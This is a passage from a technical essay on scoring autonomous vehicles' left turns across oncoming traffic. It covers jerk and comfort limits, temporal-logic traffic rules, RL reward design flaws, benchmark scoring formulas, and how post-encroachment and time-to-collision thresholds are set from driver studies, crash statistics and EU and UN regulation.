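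The likely explanation is that, at a given peak acceleration, a pulse with higher jerk is also shorter, and people may have preferred the shorter pulse. The platform also had too little room to combine strong acceleration with low jerk, as in a gentle start. The experiment suggests that limits on acceleration have better support than limits on jerk, but for these reasons it doesn't prove jerk limits wrong.

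The choice of jerk limit also affects safety. In the worked example, the AV's acceleration jumped from zero to 2 m/s² instantly, which would require infinite jerk. If jerk is limited to j, the acceleration takes 2/j seconds to build up and another 2/j seconds to fall back to zero, and the AV clears the conflict zone 1/j seconds later. The table shows the effect on Policy A, in which the AV crosses ahead of the oncoming car.

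| Jerk limit | AV clears the zone at | PET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 4.13 m/s³ (nuPlan) | 4.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 2.94 m/s³ (Hoberock) | 4.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 1 m/s³ | 5.0 s | 0.0 s |
| 0.9 m/s³ | 5.1 s | −0.1 s |

With the strictest limit, both vehicles are in the zone at the same time. The AV can avoid this by waiting for a longer gap, but only if its planner accounts for the slower start when it judges the gap.

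A real left turn adds sideways acceleration, equal to v²/r at speed v on an arc of radius r. At 4.5 m/s on a 12 m arc, it is 1.7 m/s², above Förstberg's threshold. At 3.61 m/s, the speed at which the open-source system at Mcity took the turn, it is 1.1 m/s² on the same arc, just below the threshold.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Traffic law seldom contains numbers that a computer can check. Many US states require a driver turning left to yield to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard, and let the courts decide what counts as "immediate". An engineer has to make such a rule exact before testing a run against it. Engineers often do this in signal temporal logic, which combines comparisons such as "speed is at most 10 m/s" with words such as "always" and "eventually".

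Each statement in this logic has a robustness value. A positive value means that the run kept the rule, a negative one that it broke it, and the size shows by how much. A few steps build up the value:

- The comparison x ≥ c has the value x − c.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.
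- "If P then Q" means the same as "not P, or Q".

One way to write the yielding rule is

always (if the AV is in the conflict zone, then τ ≥ 2 s),

where τ is the time until the oncoming car reaches the zone at its present speed. Once the car has left the zone, τ is infinite. If being in the zone is a plain yes-or-no condition, the robustness is

ρ = the smallest value of τ − 2 s while the AV is in the zone.

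With Policy A and the original instant start, the AV is in the zone from 2.0 s to 4.0 s, while τ falls from 3.0 s to 1.0 s. So ρ = 1.0 − 2 = −1.0 s, and the run breaks the rule by one second. In this case ρ is the post-encroachment time (PET) minus the limit, so with a limit of 0.5 s instead of 2 s, the same run would keep the rule by half a second. Writing the rule in logic makes it exact, but someone still has to choose the limit.

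Policy B breaks no rule, and its robustness is infinite unless the engineer caps it. An AV that never enters the zone gets the same perfect value. A second rule can require progress, for example "eventually, within 60 s, the AV is at least 1 m beyond the zone". Joining the two rules with "and" takes the smaller value, but the first value is in seconds and the second in metres. The engineer must first convert both to a common scale, and the choice of conversion determines which rule counts as more badly broken. The smaller value also does not show how well the AV met the other rule.

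### Progress

The simplest measure of progress is delay. Policy A clears the zone after 4.0 s and Policy B after 9.0 s, so waiting for the oncoming car adds 5 s. A run that never finishes must be assigned an agreed maximum delay.

Reward functions more often use the distance covered, because it gives the policy points at every step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, point out that if each metre counts equally, a car that always stops exactly halfway earns as much on average as one that completes half of its trips and declines the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. On a left turn, stopping halfway is also dangerous, because that is roughly where the conflict zone lies. If every metre forward earns points, a policy may also learn to collect them by driving in circles.

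### From a series to one number

Jerk changes throughout a run, so it must be reduced to a single value for scoring. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* uses the worst value. *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* uses the average, and *Rigid Communication Topologies* (2024), a study of vehicles driving in convoy, sums the squared values. Another option is to measure how long jerk exceeds a limit.

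These choices can reverse the ranking of, for example, two 10 s runs in which the AV's acceleration rises from zero to 2 m/s² and later returns to zero. Each change takes 1 s in the gradual run and 0.25 s in the abrupt run.

| Reduction of jerk to one number | Gradual run | Abrupt run | Smoother by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 2 m/s³ | 8 m/s³ | gradual |
| Average size | 0.4 m/s³ | 0.4 m/s³ | neither |
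| Average square | 0.8 | 3.2 | gradual |
| Time above 0.9 m/s³ | 2.0 s | 0.5 s | abrupt |

The tie occurs because the average size of jerk over a given period depends only on how much the acceleration changes in total, not on how suddenly it changes. The average falls if the AV waits longer before the turn, because jerk is zero while it stands still. Averaging is even worse for a safety margin, since half a minute of empty road would dilute the effect of a near miss.

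### Weighted sums

The usual next step is to multiply each term's value by a weight and add the results. The safety term may be one of the safety margins described earlier. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards based on the time between the AV leaving a conflict area and another vehicle arriving, which is predicted PET under another name.

Designers usually choose the weights by judgement. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives two-thirds of the weight of its three running terms to keeping a safe distance, because the task is safety-critical. A weighting like this may still guarantee little safety, as a small case shows.

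In this example, Policy A can start briskly, with a peak jerk of 4 m/s³, or gently, with a peak jerk of 1.25 m/s³. The safety score is PET divided by 2 s, and the comfort score is 1 minus the ratio of peak jerk to 4 m/s³. Safety has a weight of two-thirds and comfort one-third.

| | Brisk start | Gentle start |
|---|---|---|
| AV clears the zone at | 4.26 s | 4.81 s |
| PET | 0.74 s | 0.19 s |
| Safety score | 0.37 | 0.09 |
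| Comfort score | 0 | 0.69 |
| Weighted sum | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The gentle start scores better because its comfort outweighs its smaller safety margin. The oncoming car is less than 3 m from the zone when the AV leaves it, compared with 11 m for the brisk start. Safety would need more than 71% of the weight to reverse the result. This threshold has to be worked out for each case because it depends on the speed and the scale used for jerk.

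### Gates: the nuPlan and NAVSIM scores

A gate multiplies the whole score by zero when something unacceptable happens. nuPlan combines four gates with a weighted average:

score = C × A × D × P × (5T + 5E + 4L + 2K) / 16.

The gates are:

- C, which is 0 after a collision that was the AV's fault, or 0.5 if it hit only a single object such as a traffic cone;
- A, which is 0 if the AV left the drivable area;
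- D, which is 0 or 0.5 if it drove against the direction of traffic, depending on how far;
- P, which is 0 if it covered less than a fifth of the distance that the human driver covered in the recording.

In the average, T is 1 if time to collision (TTC) never fell below 0.95 s, and E is progress compared with the human driver's. L measures compliance with the speed limit, and K is 1 if acceleration, jerk and rotation all stayed within their comfort limits.

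NAVSIM first used a shorter version with only C and A as gates:

score = C × A × (5T + 5E + 2K) / 12.

Its second version, from 2025, has an extended score. For a single scene this is

score = C × A × D × R × (5T + 5E + 2W + 2K + 2X) / 16,

where R is 0 if the AV ran a red light, W measures lane keeping, and X compares successive plans to check that the AV doesn't keep changing its mind abruptly. If the human driver in the recording failed one of the tests, the AV passes it automatically. This avoids punishing an AV for, say, crossing a line to get round a parked van, but it also excuses any bad habit that the human had.

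The gates fix two serious faults of a plain sum. Comfort can no longer make up for an at-fault collision, and in nuPlan an AV that doesn't move when the human driver turned also scores zero. Near misses, however, are still averaged with the other metrics. A nuPlan run that fails the TTC test but is otherwise perfect scores 11/16, or 0.69.

nuPlan's safety and comfort terms would be identical for the brisk and gentle starts, because neither run has a collision, TTC stays at about 2 s or more in both, and both peak jerks are below 4.13 m/s³. Yet one start has four times the PET of the other. Neither benchmark measures PET or checks whether the AV yielded.

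A gate also makes the score discontinuous. Two runs can be almost identical, yet score close to 1 if the car passes a centimetre from the other car and exactly 0 if it touches it. This jump makes the score harder to model, as in the T-junction experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues.

### Priority orders and rulebooks

A strict priority order goes further than a gate. In 2019, engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed a general form of it called rulebooks. Each rule measures how badly a run violated it, and the rulebook ranks the rules. To compare two runs, one starts with the highest-ranked rule and moves to the next only if the runs tie. The ranking may be partial, so the designer can leave two rules unranked against each other.

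For the left turn, a rulebook might put "no collision" first, "PET of at least 1 s" second, a jerk limit third and delay last. Both starts satisfy the first rule. The brisk start violates the second by 0.26 s and the gentle start by 0.81 s, so the brisk start ranks higher, regardless of jerk or delay.

The same strictness can produce silly results, because a difference of 0.01 s in PET, which may be only sensor noise, outweighs any amount of jerk or delay. The designer can soften this by treating small violations as ties, or by setting the required PET low enough that most sensible runs satisfy it. But these limits then set the trade-off between safety and the other criteria, as the weights did in the sum, and they need just as much justification.

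A related method treats safety as a hard constraint and trades off comfort and progress only among the actions that satisfy it. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to occluded junctions. Before each action, a safety check assumes that hidden cars are as close and as fast as they could be. It allows the action only if the AV could still stop short of the conflict zone or leave it in time, with some margin. The policy earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses points whenever it picks an action that the check rejects.

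There were no collisions in simulation, either in training or in evaluation. The learned policy needed 83% fewer safety interventions than a rule-based one that always took the fastest safe action, and crossed only slightly more slowly. When Kamran and colleagues raised the jerk limit for the rule-based policy's emergency manoeuvres, that policy crossed sooner but less smoothly.

The safety constraint makes the remaining weights less dangerous. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Ren and Lauer, 2021) applies a similar method to merging, with weights on jerk that range from 0.005 to 5,000 depending on the manoeuvre and the part of it. In an ordinary weighted sum, a millionfold increase in the jerk weight could easily make jerk outweigh safety. In this method it changes only how the AV gives way, because every manoeuvre has to satisfy the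 same safety constraint.

Safety itself may involve conflicting goals. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AV with a cyclist cutting in ahead and another vehicle close behind. Braking lowers the risk of hitting the cyclist but raises the risk of being hit from behind. If both dangers have equal weight in training, the two corrections to the policy can cancel out, and the policy learns nothing useful from the situation. *BAP-SRL* therefore keeps a separate constraint for each source of danger and gives more weight to whichever is more critical at that moment. The paper reports fewer collisions than with existing methods in the CARLA simulator. However, the constraints limit each danger only on average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy them and still crash in some.

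### The crash rates that reward functions accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving to find out what published reward functions would reward. They examined ten of the papers closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They also devised eight sanity checks. Two of these require only the points that a reward function gives to three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked.

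A reward function should score staying parked higher than a certain crash. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to test this, and in seven the crash scored higher. One was a racing game, which shouldn't be judged by road standards. The reward published with CARLA is a clearer example, as it gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a totally destroyed car. Knox and colleagues estimate that driving half of a 1 km route and then crashing earns 501 points, while staying parked earns none.

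The next check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the share of trips that succeed, this is where

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash).

One of the two rewards that passed the first test is for crossing junctions with a blocked view. It takes away 0.01 points per step of 0.2 s and 10 points for a collision, and gives 1 point for getting across. For a left turn that takes 4 s, with a time limit of 20 s, the scores are:

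| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes the turn | 0.8 |
| Stays put until time runs out | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10.1 |

The balance is at p = 9.1/10.9, or 83.5%, so a policy that crashed in one turn out of seven would still score better than one that stayed put. This balance point corresponds to one collision every 0.11 km. For the most cautious of the nine rewards, it is one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than even this second rate. Their figure for drunk teenagers is rough, but even a tenfold error would hardly affect the comparison.

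A realistic collision penalty for the junction reward would be about 220,000 points instead of 10. With that penalty, driving and staying put would score the same on average if collisions happened at the rate Cruise gave for crashes like that of June 2022, one in more than 123,560 left turns.

A policy that starts training with such a penalty can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The same problem explains how the low penalties came about, since all eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A weight chosen that way reflects what helped one algorithm to learn and is a poor measure of how bad a crash is.

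Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every term in money, so that the sum needs no weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Using money would at least make the trade-offs visible, but someone would still have to put a price on a jolt or a broken traffic rule.

### Repairs since then

Low crash penalties are still in use. Leng and colleagues give 100 points for reaching the goal and take away 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes away 10 for hitting another vehicle. If staying parked scores zero, these terms alone favour driving until about 67% of trips end in a crash in the first study and 71% in the second. The finished policies are far safer than that, partly because both studies also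 limit risk outside the reward. Risk limits probably belong there, but this means the reward alone does not show how safe a policy is.

Other repairs change the form of the reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) arranges its terms in levels, with a risk term based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that covers crossing paths. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a gate. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 s and gives any stretch with a collision −5, regardless of progress before the collision. This removes the fault in the CARLA reward, where distance covered could offset a crash. In other stretches, it multiplies progress by factors for TTC, comfort and other qualities. The TTC factor can cut the points for progress by 90%, while the comfort factor can only halve them. Better comfort can therefore still offset a worse TTC, but only to a limited extent.

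In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) remove comfort from the score. They argue that policies trained in popular simulators avoid collisions by braking and swerving at the last second, far more violently than any human would, and that this inflates the policies' safety results. A weighted penalty makes such manoeuvres rarer but does not rule them out, so at every step their software calculates which accelerations and steering movements stay within comfort limits and lets the policy choose only from those. With this restriction, violations fell below 1%.

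This makes the simulated safety figures more believable, but a real AV could not treat comfort as absolute. In the worked example, an AV that may brake at 4 m/s² can abandon the turn up to 1.6 s after starting it and still stop short of the zone. If braking were limited to Hoberock's upper figure of about 1.5 m/s², the AV would have to abandon the turn by 1.3 s. After that, the comfort limit would force it to continue into a crossing it had already judged unsafe. The limit therefore needs an exception for emergencies, which restores a priority order with safety first.

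### What a mixed score hides

Even a well-designed combined score loses information. A nuPlan run that fails only the TTC test scores 0.69. A run with no near miss that breaks a comfort limit and covers 40% of the human driver's distance gets the same score, since 5 + 2 + 4 + 0 is also 11. The scores match even though the first AV needs to judge gaps better and the second is slow and rough. A score of zero can mean that the AV crashed, drove on the pavement or never left the yield point.

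The problem grows when an engineer counts failures over many runs. Suppose 5% of turns exceed a jerk limit and another 0.01% come dangerously close to a collision. If g is negative in both cases, the failure rate is 5.01%. A software update that doubled the number of dangerous turns would raise it to only 5.02%, a change that is easy to miss. An update that made the ride smoother but the crossing more dangerous could lower the failure rate and so look like an improvement.

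Leaving the other terms out of g avoids this, but then a policy that never turns has no failures. The most practical answer is to use g for safety alone and set separate requirements for the rest, such as the share of turns completed within a minute and the share within a comfort limit. A developer choosing one policy must still weigh these figures against each other, and a rulebook is a reasonable way to do it. The separate figures stay on record, so anyone who disagrees with the ranking can see where the chosen policy did worse than the alternatives.

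## How large a margin counts as enough

Whether Policy A's post-encroachment time (PET) of 1.0 s is enough depends on the failure threshold. Engineers base this threshold on the margins that human drivers keep, the link between near misses and crashes, or the law, because physics does not determine it.

### The gaps that human drivers accept

Much of the research on left turns concerns the accepted gap. *Comparison of safety and kinematic patterns of automated vehicles turning left* (Junghans, Krauns and colleagues, 2021) summarises several earlier studies. In a simulation study by Zhou and colleagues, half of the drivers who had declined one gap turned when the next was about 5 s long. After 15 declined gaps, about 4 s was enough. Ragland and colleagues found that acceptable gaps ranged from 3 to 12 s.

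Policy A accepts a gap of 5.0 s, as an ordinary driver would, but the AV turns more slowly. A driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² to 6 m/s clears the conflict zone in 3.2 s, which leaves a PET of 1.8 s from the same gap, compared with the AV's 1.0 s. A gap limit copied from human drivers therefore gives a slower vehicle a smaller margin. The limit may also reflect impatience, since drivers accept shorter gaps after a long wait, and there is no reason for an AV to imitate that.

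### The comfort zone and the dread zone

Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015), in *Quantifying drivers’ comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries in left turn across path/opposite direction*, measured the margin and distinguished two limits. Drivers do not normally leave their comfort zone, but they will if they have a reason, such as being late. The "dread zone" lies further out, and drivers will not enter it voluntarily even with such a reason.

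The experiment took place at an artificial T-junction on a Swedish airfield. The oncoming car was a full-sized balloon vehicle that drove at a constant 50 km/h and never reacted. Robots controlled the speed of the participant's car until about 20 m before the junction. The participant then took over and turned either in front of the balloon car or behind it.

From run to run, the researchers lengthened the gap until the driver turned in front of the balloon car, then shortened it in steps of 0.2 s until the driver waited. They took the post-encroachment time (PET) in the last turn in front of the balloon car as that driver's limit. Each driver did this twice, first driving as on an ordinary trip and then as if very late for a job interview.

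| Median at the driver's limit | Comfortable | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| PET | 2.26 s | 1.50 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 3.23 m/s² | 4.12 m/s² |

Every driver left a smaller PET when hurried, by roughly 30% on average, so a cautious driver in a hurry might still leave a larger PET than a bold driver at ease. Sideways acceleration also rose with hurry for most drivers, but not all, by about 1 m/s² on average. Even in comfortable driving, it was far above the 1.18 m/s² at which half of Förstberg's train passengers were uncomfortable. People evidently tolerate more when they are steering, so a driver's comfort limit is a poor guide to what an AV's passengers will accept.

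The PET figures come from only 20 drivers, all employees of Volvo or the safety supplier Autoliv. They were also only pretending to be late. Drivers whose questionnaire answers suggested that they followed rules more closely left smaller margins when hurried. Bärgman and colleagues suspect that these drivers were more willing to follow the instruction to hurry, so the hurried figure may partly reflect how obedient the drivers were.

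They recommend that an AV turning left stay within the comfort zone for both PET and sideways acceleration. It might leave that zone in certain situations, but should enter the dread zone only to avoid an imminent crash. Policy A's PET of 1.0 s is well inside the typical driver's dread zone. Policy B's PET of 1.4 s is also below 1.50 s, but that figure does not apply to Policy B, because the experiment measured how closely people turn in front of a car and Policy B turns behind one. Turning behind is less dangerous if the AV stalls, so a PET threshold should depend on which vehicle crosses first.

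### The Braunschweig comparison

Junghans and colleagues compared an AV with human drivers at a real junction with traffic lights in Braunschweig, Germany. Cameras recorded the AV, a research vehicle called TEASY 3 with a safety driver on board, turning left in May and June 2019. The analysis used 27 of its turns and 70 turns that human drivers made within ten minutes of one of the AV's.

The median PET was 6.35 s for the AV and 1.73 s for the human drivers. The AV's figure mostly reflects how slowly it set off once the road was clear, rather than a large safety advantage. It never turned through a gap between oncoming cars, but stopped every time and let them all pass, declining gaps of up to about 8 s. Its sensors had a limited range, its software treated every oncoming lane as occupied if any of them was, and its developers had restricted its acceleration so that the safety driver could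 intervene. Junghans and colleagues conclude that the margin could be much smaller at a comparable level of safety, but warn that they had little data.

The human figure is a more useful benchmark, but it also needs careful interpretation. The post-encroachment time (PET) at this junction covers turns behind an oncoming car as well as turns in front of one. It also varied with a driver's place in the queue. The median was 1.64 s for drivers who were first in line and 2.94 s for those who were second, possibly because the car in front blocked their view.

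### How far the published limits differ

Bärgman and colleagues trace a common PET limit to work by van der Horst in 1990 and Nobukawa in 2011, which treated 2 s or less as safety-critical. With that limit, more than half of the human turns in Braunschweig would count as safety-critical, so a performance function based on it would be of little use for distinguishing dangerous driving from ordinary driving.

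Limits on time to collision (TTC) range from 0.5 s to 1.5 s. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, labels a run unsafe if TTC falls below 0.5 s and sets the near-miss limit at 1.0 s. It describes both values as consistent with established practice. But *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that used 1.5 s, and uses 1.0 s when examining individual cases.

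| Limit | Source | Meaning of a lower value |
|---|---|---|
| TTC of 0.5 s | Ferrag and colleagues | unsafe run |
| TTC of 0.95 s | nuPlan | failed TTC test |
| TTC of 1.0 s | Ferrag and colleagues | near miss |
| TTC of 1.5 s | studies cited by Yan and colleagues | warning |
| PET of 1.50 s | Bärgman and colleagues | closer than the typical hurried driver will turn |
| PET of 2.0 s | van der Horst | safety-critical |
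| PET of 2.26 s | Bärgman and colleagues | closer than is comfortable for the typical driver |

Policy A, with a lowest TTC of about 3.5 s, meets every TTC limit in the table but none of the PET limits. Anyone who takes a threshold from the literature has to check which measure, manoeuvre and purpose it was meant for. A limit for sounding an alarm on a motorway is not obviously relevant to how much room to leave in a left turn.

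### From near misses to crashes

Engineers can use crash data to choose a limit that does not depend on what drivers find comfortable. The simplest method uses the ratio of crashes to near misses. If a type of junction has one crash for every 1,000 near misses, an engineer can estimate the number of crashes by counting near misses and dividing by 1,000. But engineers have to wait for enough crashes to work out the ratio, and it may differ between junctions and between drivers.

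Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate rare floods, can produce an estimate before any crash has happened. It uses how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer. For PET in turns made in front of an oncoming car, the steps are:

1. Record many turns and pick a limit that few of them fall below, such as 1 s.
2. For each turn below the limit, calculate the shortfall. A PET of 0.7 s has a shortfall of 0.3 s. A shortfall of 1 s means a PET of zero, which stands for a crash.
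3. Fit a curve to the shortfalls. For a sufficiently extreme limit, the theory shows that most distributions approach the same family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution:

   P(shortfall > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ).

In the formula, σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly extreme values become less likely. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−z/σ). The expected number of crashes is the curve's value at z = 1 s multiplied by the number of near misses.

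Suppose a camera records 1,000 turns with a PET below 1 s, and they fall short of 1 s by an average of 0.15 s. This average equals σ/(1 − ξ), so each choice of ξ fixes σ. The table shows how much the results depend on ξ.

| ξ | σ | Expected crashes per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.165 s | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.15 s | 1.3 |
| +0.1 | 0.135 s | 3.9 |

The highest estimate is more than 40 times the lowest, although the average near miss is the same in all three cases. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so it would be hard to tell from the data which row applies. With 1,000, it is about 0.03, which narrows the range of estimates but still leaves it wide.

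Unlike a comfort limit, a limit justified by crash data must specify how often runs may fall below it. Suppose a developer tolerates one crash in 10 million turns. If there are 1.3 crashes per 1,000 near misses, at most one turn in about 13,000 may have a PET below 1 s. If there are 3.9 crashes per 1,000 near misses, at most one turn in 39,000 may.

All of this assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. That is plausible for a driver who habitually cuts in front of oncoming cars. It is less plausible for an AV that keeps a generous margin in every turn until it fails to detect a car, or mispredicts where one is going, as a Cruise AV did in June 2022. Such a failure may happen without increasingly close near misses beforehand. A software update can also change how the AV drives, so near misses recorded with an old version may not describe the new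 one.

A PET of zero also does not always mean a crash. At the Mcity track, seven runs with a PET of zero ended without contact. The evidence that TTC predicts crashes at junctions is encouraging but limited. Liu, Prato and Markkula's study of five junctions in Leeds gives some support for using TTC to compare crash frequencies, but it does not establish a TTC limit for a single left turn.

### Testing warnings against what happened next

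Yan and colleagues judge a metric by whether it would have given a warning in time. They replay a recorded trip and, at each moment, ask whether the vehicle could still have avoided every collision, given the other vehicles' recorded movements. A computer searches for an escape path within the limits of tyre grip. If none exists, a crash is unavoidable, and a good metric should already have given a warning.

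The test uses the other vehicles' recorded movements, so it does not depend on predicting them. It does assume that those vehicles would have moved the same way if the AV had taken evasive action. This assumption is reasonable over a second or so, but less reasonable for an oncoming driver who sees the AV brake in the middle of a turn.

The researchers tested three metrics on 5,050 simulated motorway drives of 400 m each, of which 50 ended in a crash. The first was the ordinary car-following TTC. The second, the PEGASUS Criticality Metric, assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and heading, and calculates how hard the AV would have to brake or steer to avoid a crash. The third, MPrISM, developed at the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, assumes that one other vehicle acts as dangerously as it can while the AV responds as well as possible.

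MPrISM detected the largest share of the dangerous moments but raised more false alarms. The PEGASUS metric detected more dangerous moments than TTC, with about the same share of false alarms. Yan and colleagues suggest MPrISM for a safety system that must not miss any danger, and the PEGASUS metric for judging a vehicle in road tests, where false alarms would unfairly count against the vehicle.

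The method can also be used to choose a threshold. A higher threshold catches more dangerous moments but raises more false alarms. For MPrISM, which produces a kind of worst-case TTC, 0.8 s gave the best balance. This is partly because the researchers counted every alarm in a trip without a crash as false, even if the trip included a near miss, which favours a low threshold. *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, a shorter account of the method by Yan, Feng and colleagues, also cautions that the results are very sensitive to the metrics' settings and assume perfect sensors.

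A left turn can need a much earlier warning. Suppose the AV follows Policy A but starts half a second late, while the oncoming car accelerates at 2 m/s². The car reaches the zone at 3.96 s and hits the AV, which would not have cleared the zone until 4.5 s. If the AV can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², it cannot get across in time, so it must stop short of the zone. With braking of 4 m/s², it can do so if it starts braking by about 2.1 s. At that moment TTC, calculated with the vehicles' full outlines, is still 2.0 s. A TTC limit of 1.5 s would raise the alarm about 0.4 s too late, and a limit of 1.0 s about 0.9 s too late.

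On a motorway, a vehicle can often brake or change lanes until shortly before impact, but a turning AV loses its best option when it can no longer stop before the conflict zone, which may be seconds before the crash. A threshold for left turns therefore has to be based on left-turn data. Yan and colleagues applied their method to one real crash at a roundabout in Michigan, where an entering car failed to give way, but a single crash is not enough to set a limit.

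### What the law sets

European law sets a time margin for turning across oncoming traffic. The general rule in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, is that vehicles with priority should not have to slow down. Where traffic density justifies it, a weaker rule requires only that the oncoming vehicle's TTC to the point where the two paths cross never fall below a threshold that depends on that vehicle's speed. The threshold assumes that the oncoming driver takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s².

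The regulation's "TTC" is closer to the gap, since it is measured to a crossing point rather than to a predicted contact. The word "never" also needs interpreting, because every oncoming car that drives through the junction eventually reaches the crossing point. The rule makes sense only while the AV is turning, and the engineer has to decide exactly when that period begins and ends.

Under the regulation's assumptions, a driver at 15 m/s who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 22.5 + 37.5 = 60 m to stop, a distance the car covers in 4.0 s at its original speed. With Policy A, the oncoming car is 5.0 s away when the AV starts, 3.0 s when the AV enters the zone and 1.0 s when the AV leaves. A 4.0 s limit would therefore be met at the start but broken before the AV entered the zone. If the limit applied until the AV had cleared the zone, it would require a PET of at least 4.0 s, far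 more than human drivers usually leave.

The next table shows the waiting time such limits cause, assuming random traffic with a car every 3 s on average and an AV that needs 4.0 s to clear the zone.

| Required PET | Gap needed | Share of gaps long enough | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 5.0 s | 19% | 8 s |
| 1.50 s | 5.5 s | 16% | 10 s |
| 2.26 s | 6.3 s | 12% | 15 s |
| 4.0 s | 8.0 s | 7% | 32 s |

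Moving from the hurried driver's limit to the comfortable driver's adds only about 5 s to the wait. A post-encroachment time (PET) of 4.0 s doubles the wait again, and the difference would be larger in heavier traffic.

Manufacturers may depart from the regulation's parameters, but they must then document their own metrics and assumptions, show that these leave no unreasonable risk, and support them with data from vehicles in service. The regulation also gives an indicative overall target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on current EU accident data. That target covers the whole service and cannot be converted directly into a margin for a single turn.

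For pedestrians, the regulation sets an outcome instead of a time. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the AV must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, whatever manoeuvre it is making. If something hides the pedestrian, the AV must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. An AV turning at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) could meet that requirement only by stopping.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It replaced the drawing that illustrates the distances for turning and crossing but did not change the thresholds. Most of the new text concerns automated parking. One of the stated reasons for the amendment is alignment with the evolving vehicle rules of UNECE, the United Nations body that oversees regulations such as UN Regulation 157.

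UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, not left turns across traffic. The system may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions, according to the text on MarkLines, an automotive information site. The regulation is relevant here for its standard. Where it gives no specific rule, the system must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could, according to the version on Lexploria, a legal research site.

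The regulation makes this standard more exact for a vehicle that cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s and TTC was above a calculated value. The EU regulation has a similar rule with the same 0.72 s. When the AV is 40 km/h faster than the vehicle cutting in, it must avoid a collision if TTC is above 1.18 s. For an AV carrying standing or unbelted passengers, the figure is 2.47 s because the threshold is calculated for gentler braking. These values define what an AV must be able to handle and should not be read as comfortable margins.

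### Whether human margins suit a machine

The EU regulation assumes that an AV starts emergency braking within 0.1 s, compared with 1.5 s for the human driver who has priority. This suggests that an AV could safely leave less room than a person. Its faster reaction helps while it can still abandon the turn, which with Policy A is until about 1.6 s after the start. The AV can respond in time to anything it notices in the first 1.5 s, while a person would have to notice the problem almost immediately.

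Once the AV is in the conflict zone, its quick reactions help much less, because after a stall the outcome depends on the oncoming driver. A threshold that protects against a stall should therefore use the human reaction time.

Human margins also depend partly on the other driver. Bärgman and colleagues point out that in real traffic an oncoming driver who sees a car about to turn will often slow down a little, which increases the margin for both. The 1.73 s measured in Braunschweig may partly reflect this slowing, whereas the balloon car did not slow down. An AV that aims for 1.73 s and relies on the oncoming driver to slow down may not get that margin if the driver cannot tell what the AV is about to do.

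The other main difference is prediction. A person may guess from small cues that an oncoming driver is speeding up, while an AV may miss those cues even though it measures the car's position far more accurately. The AV's margin should cover its own errors, which an engineer can estimate one by one. Suppose the AV in the worked example may misjudge the oncoming car's distance by 3 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s. With both errors, the car could reach the zone almost 0.4 s earlier than predicted. An unexpected acceleration of 1 m/s² would bring it there about 0.6 s early. A response delay like the one in Oh and colleagues' simulation takes away another 0.5 s. The total is about 1.5 s, which happens to equal the hurried driver's limit but has a different justification. The AV would need a larger margin if heavy rain made its sensors less accurate, and a smaller one if it responded faster.

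Adding the errors is cautious, because they will seldom all occur at once. But the resulting margin covers only the risk of contact. Even if the AV's calculations are perfect, a driver who has priority may brake hard when the AV crosses 1.5 s ahead, and a car behind may then run into that driver. The threshold should therefore be the larger of two margins: the one the AV needs for its own errors and the one that lets the oncoming driver continue without alarm. The airfield experiment could not measure the second, because nobody was driving the balloon car. Until that margin is measured, the comfortable turning driver's 2.26 s is a reasonable substitute, and it should not be lowered just because the AV has a faster computer.

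## From a performance function to a failure probability

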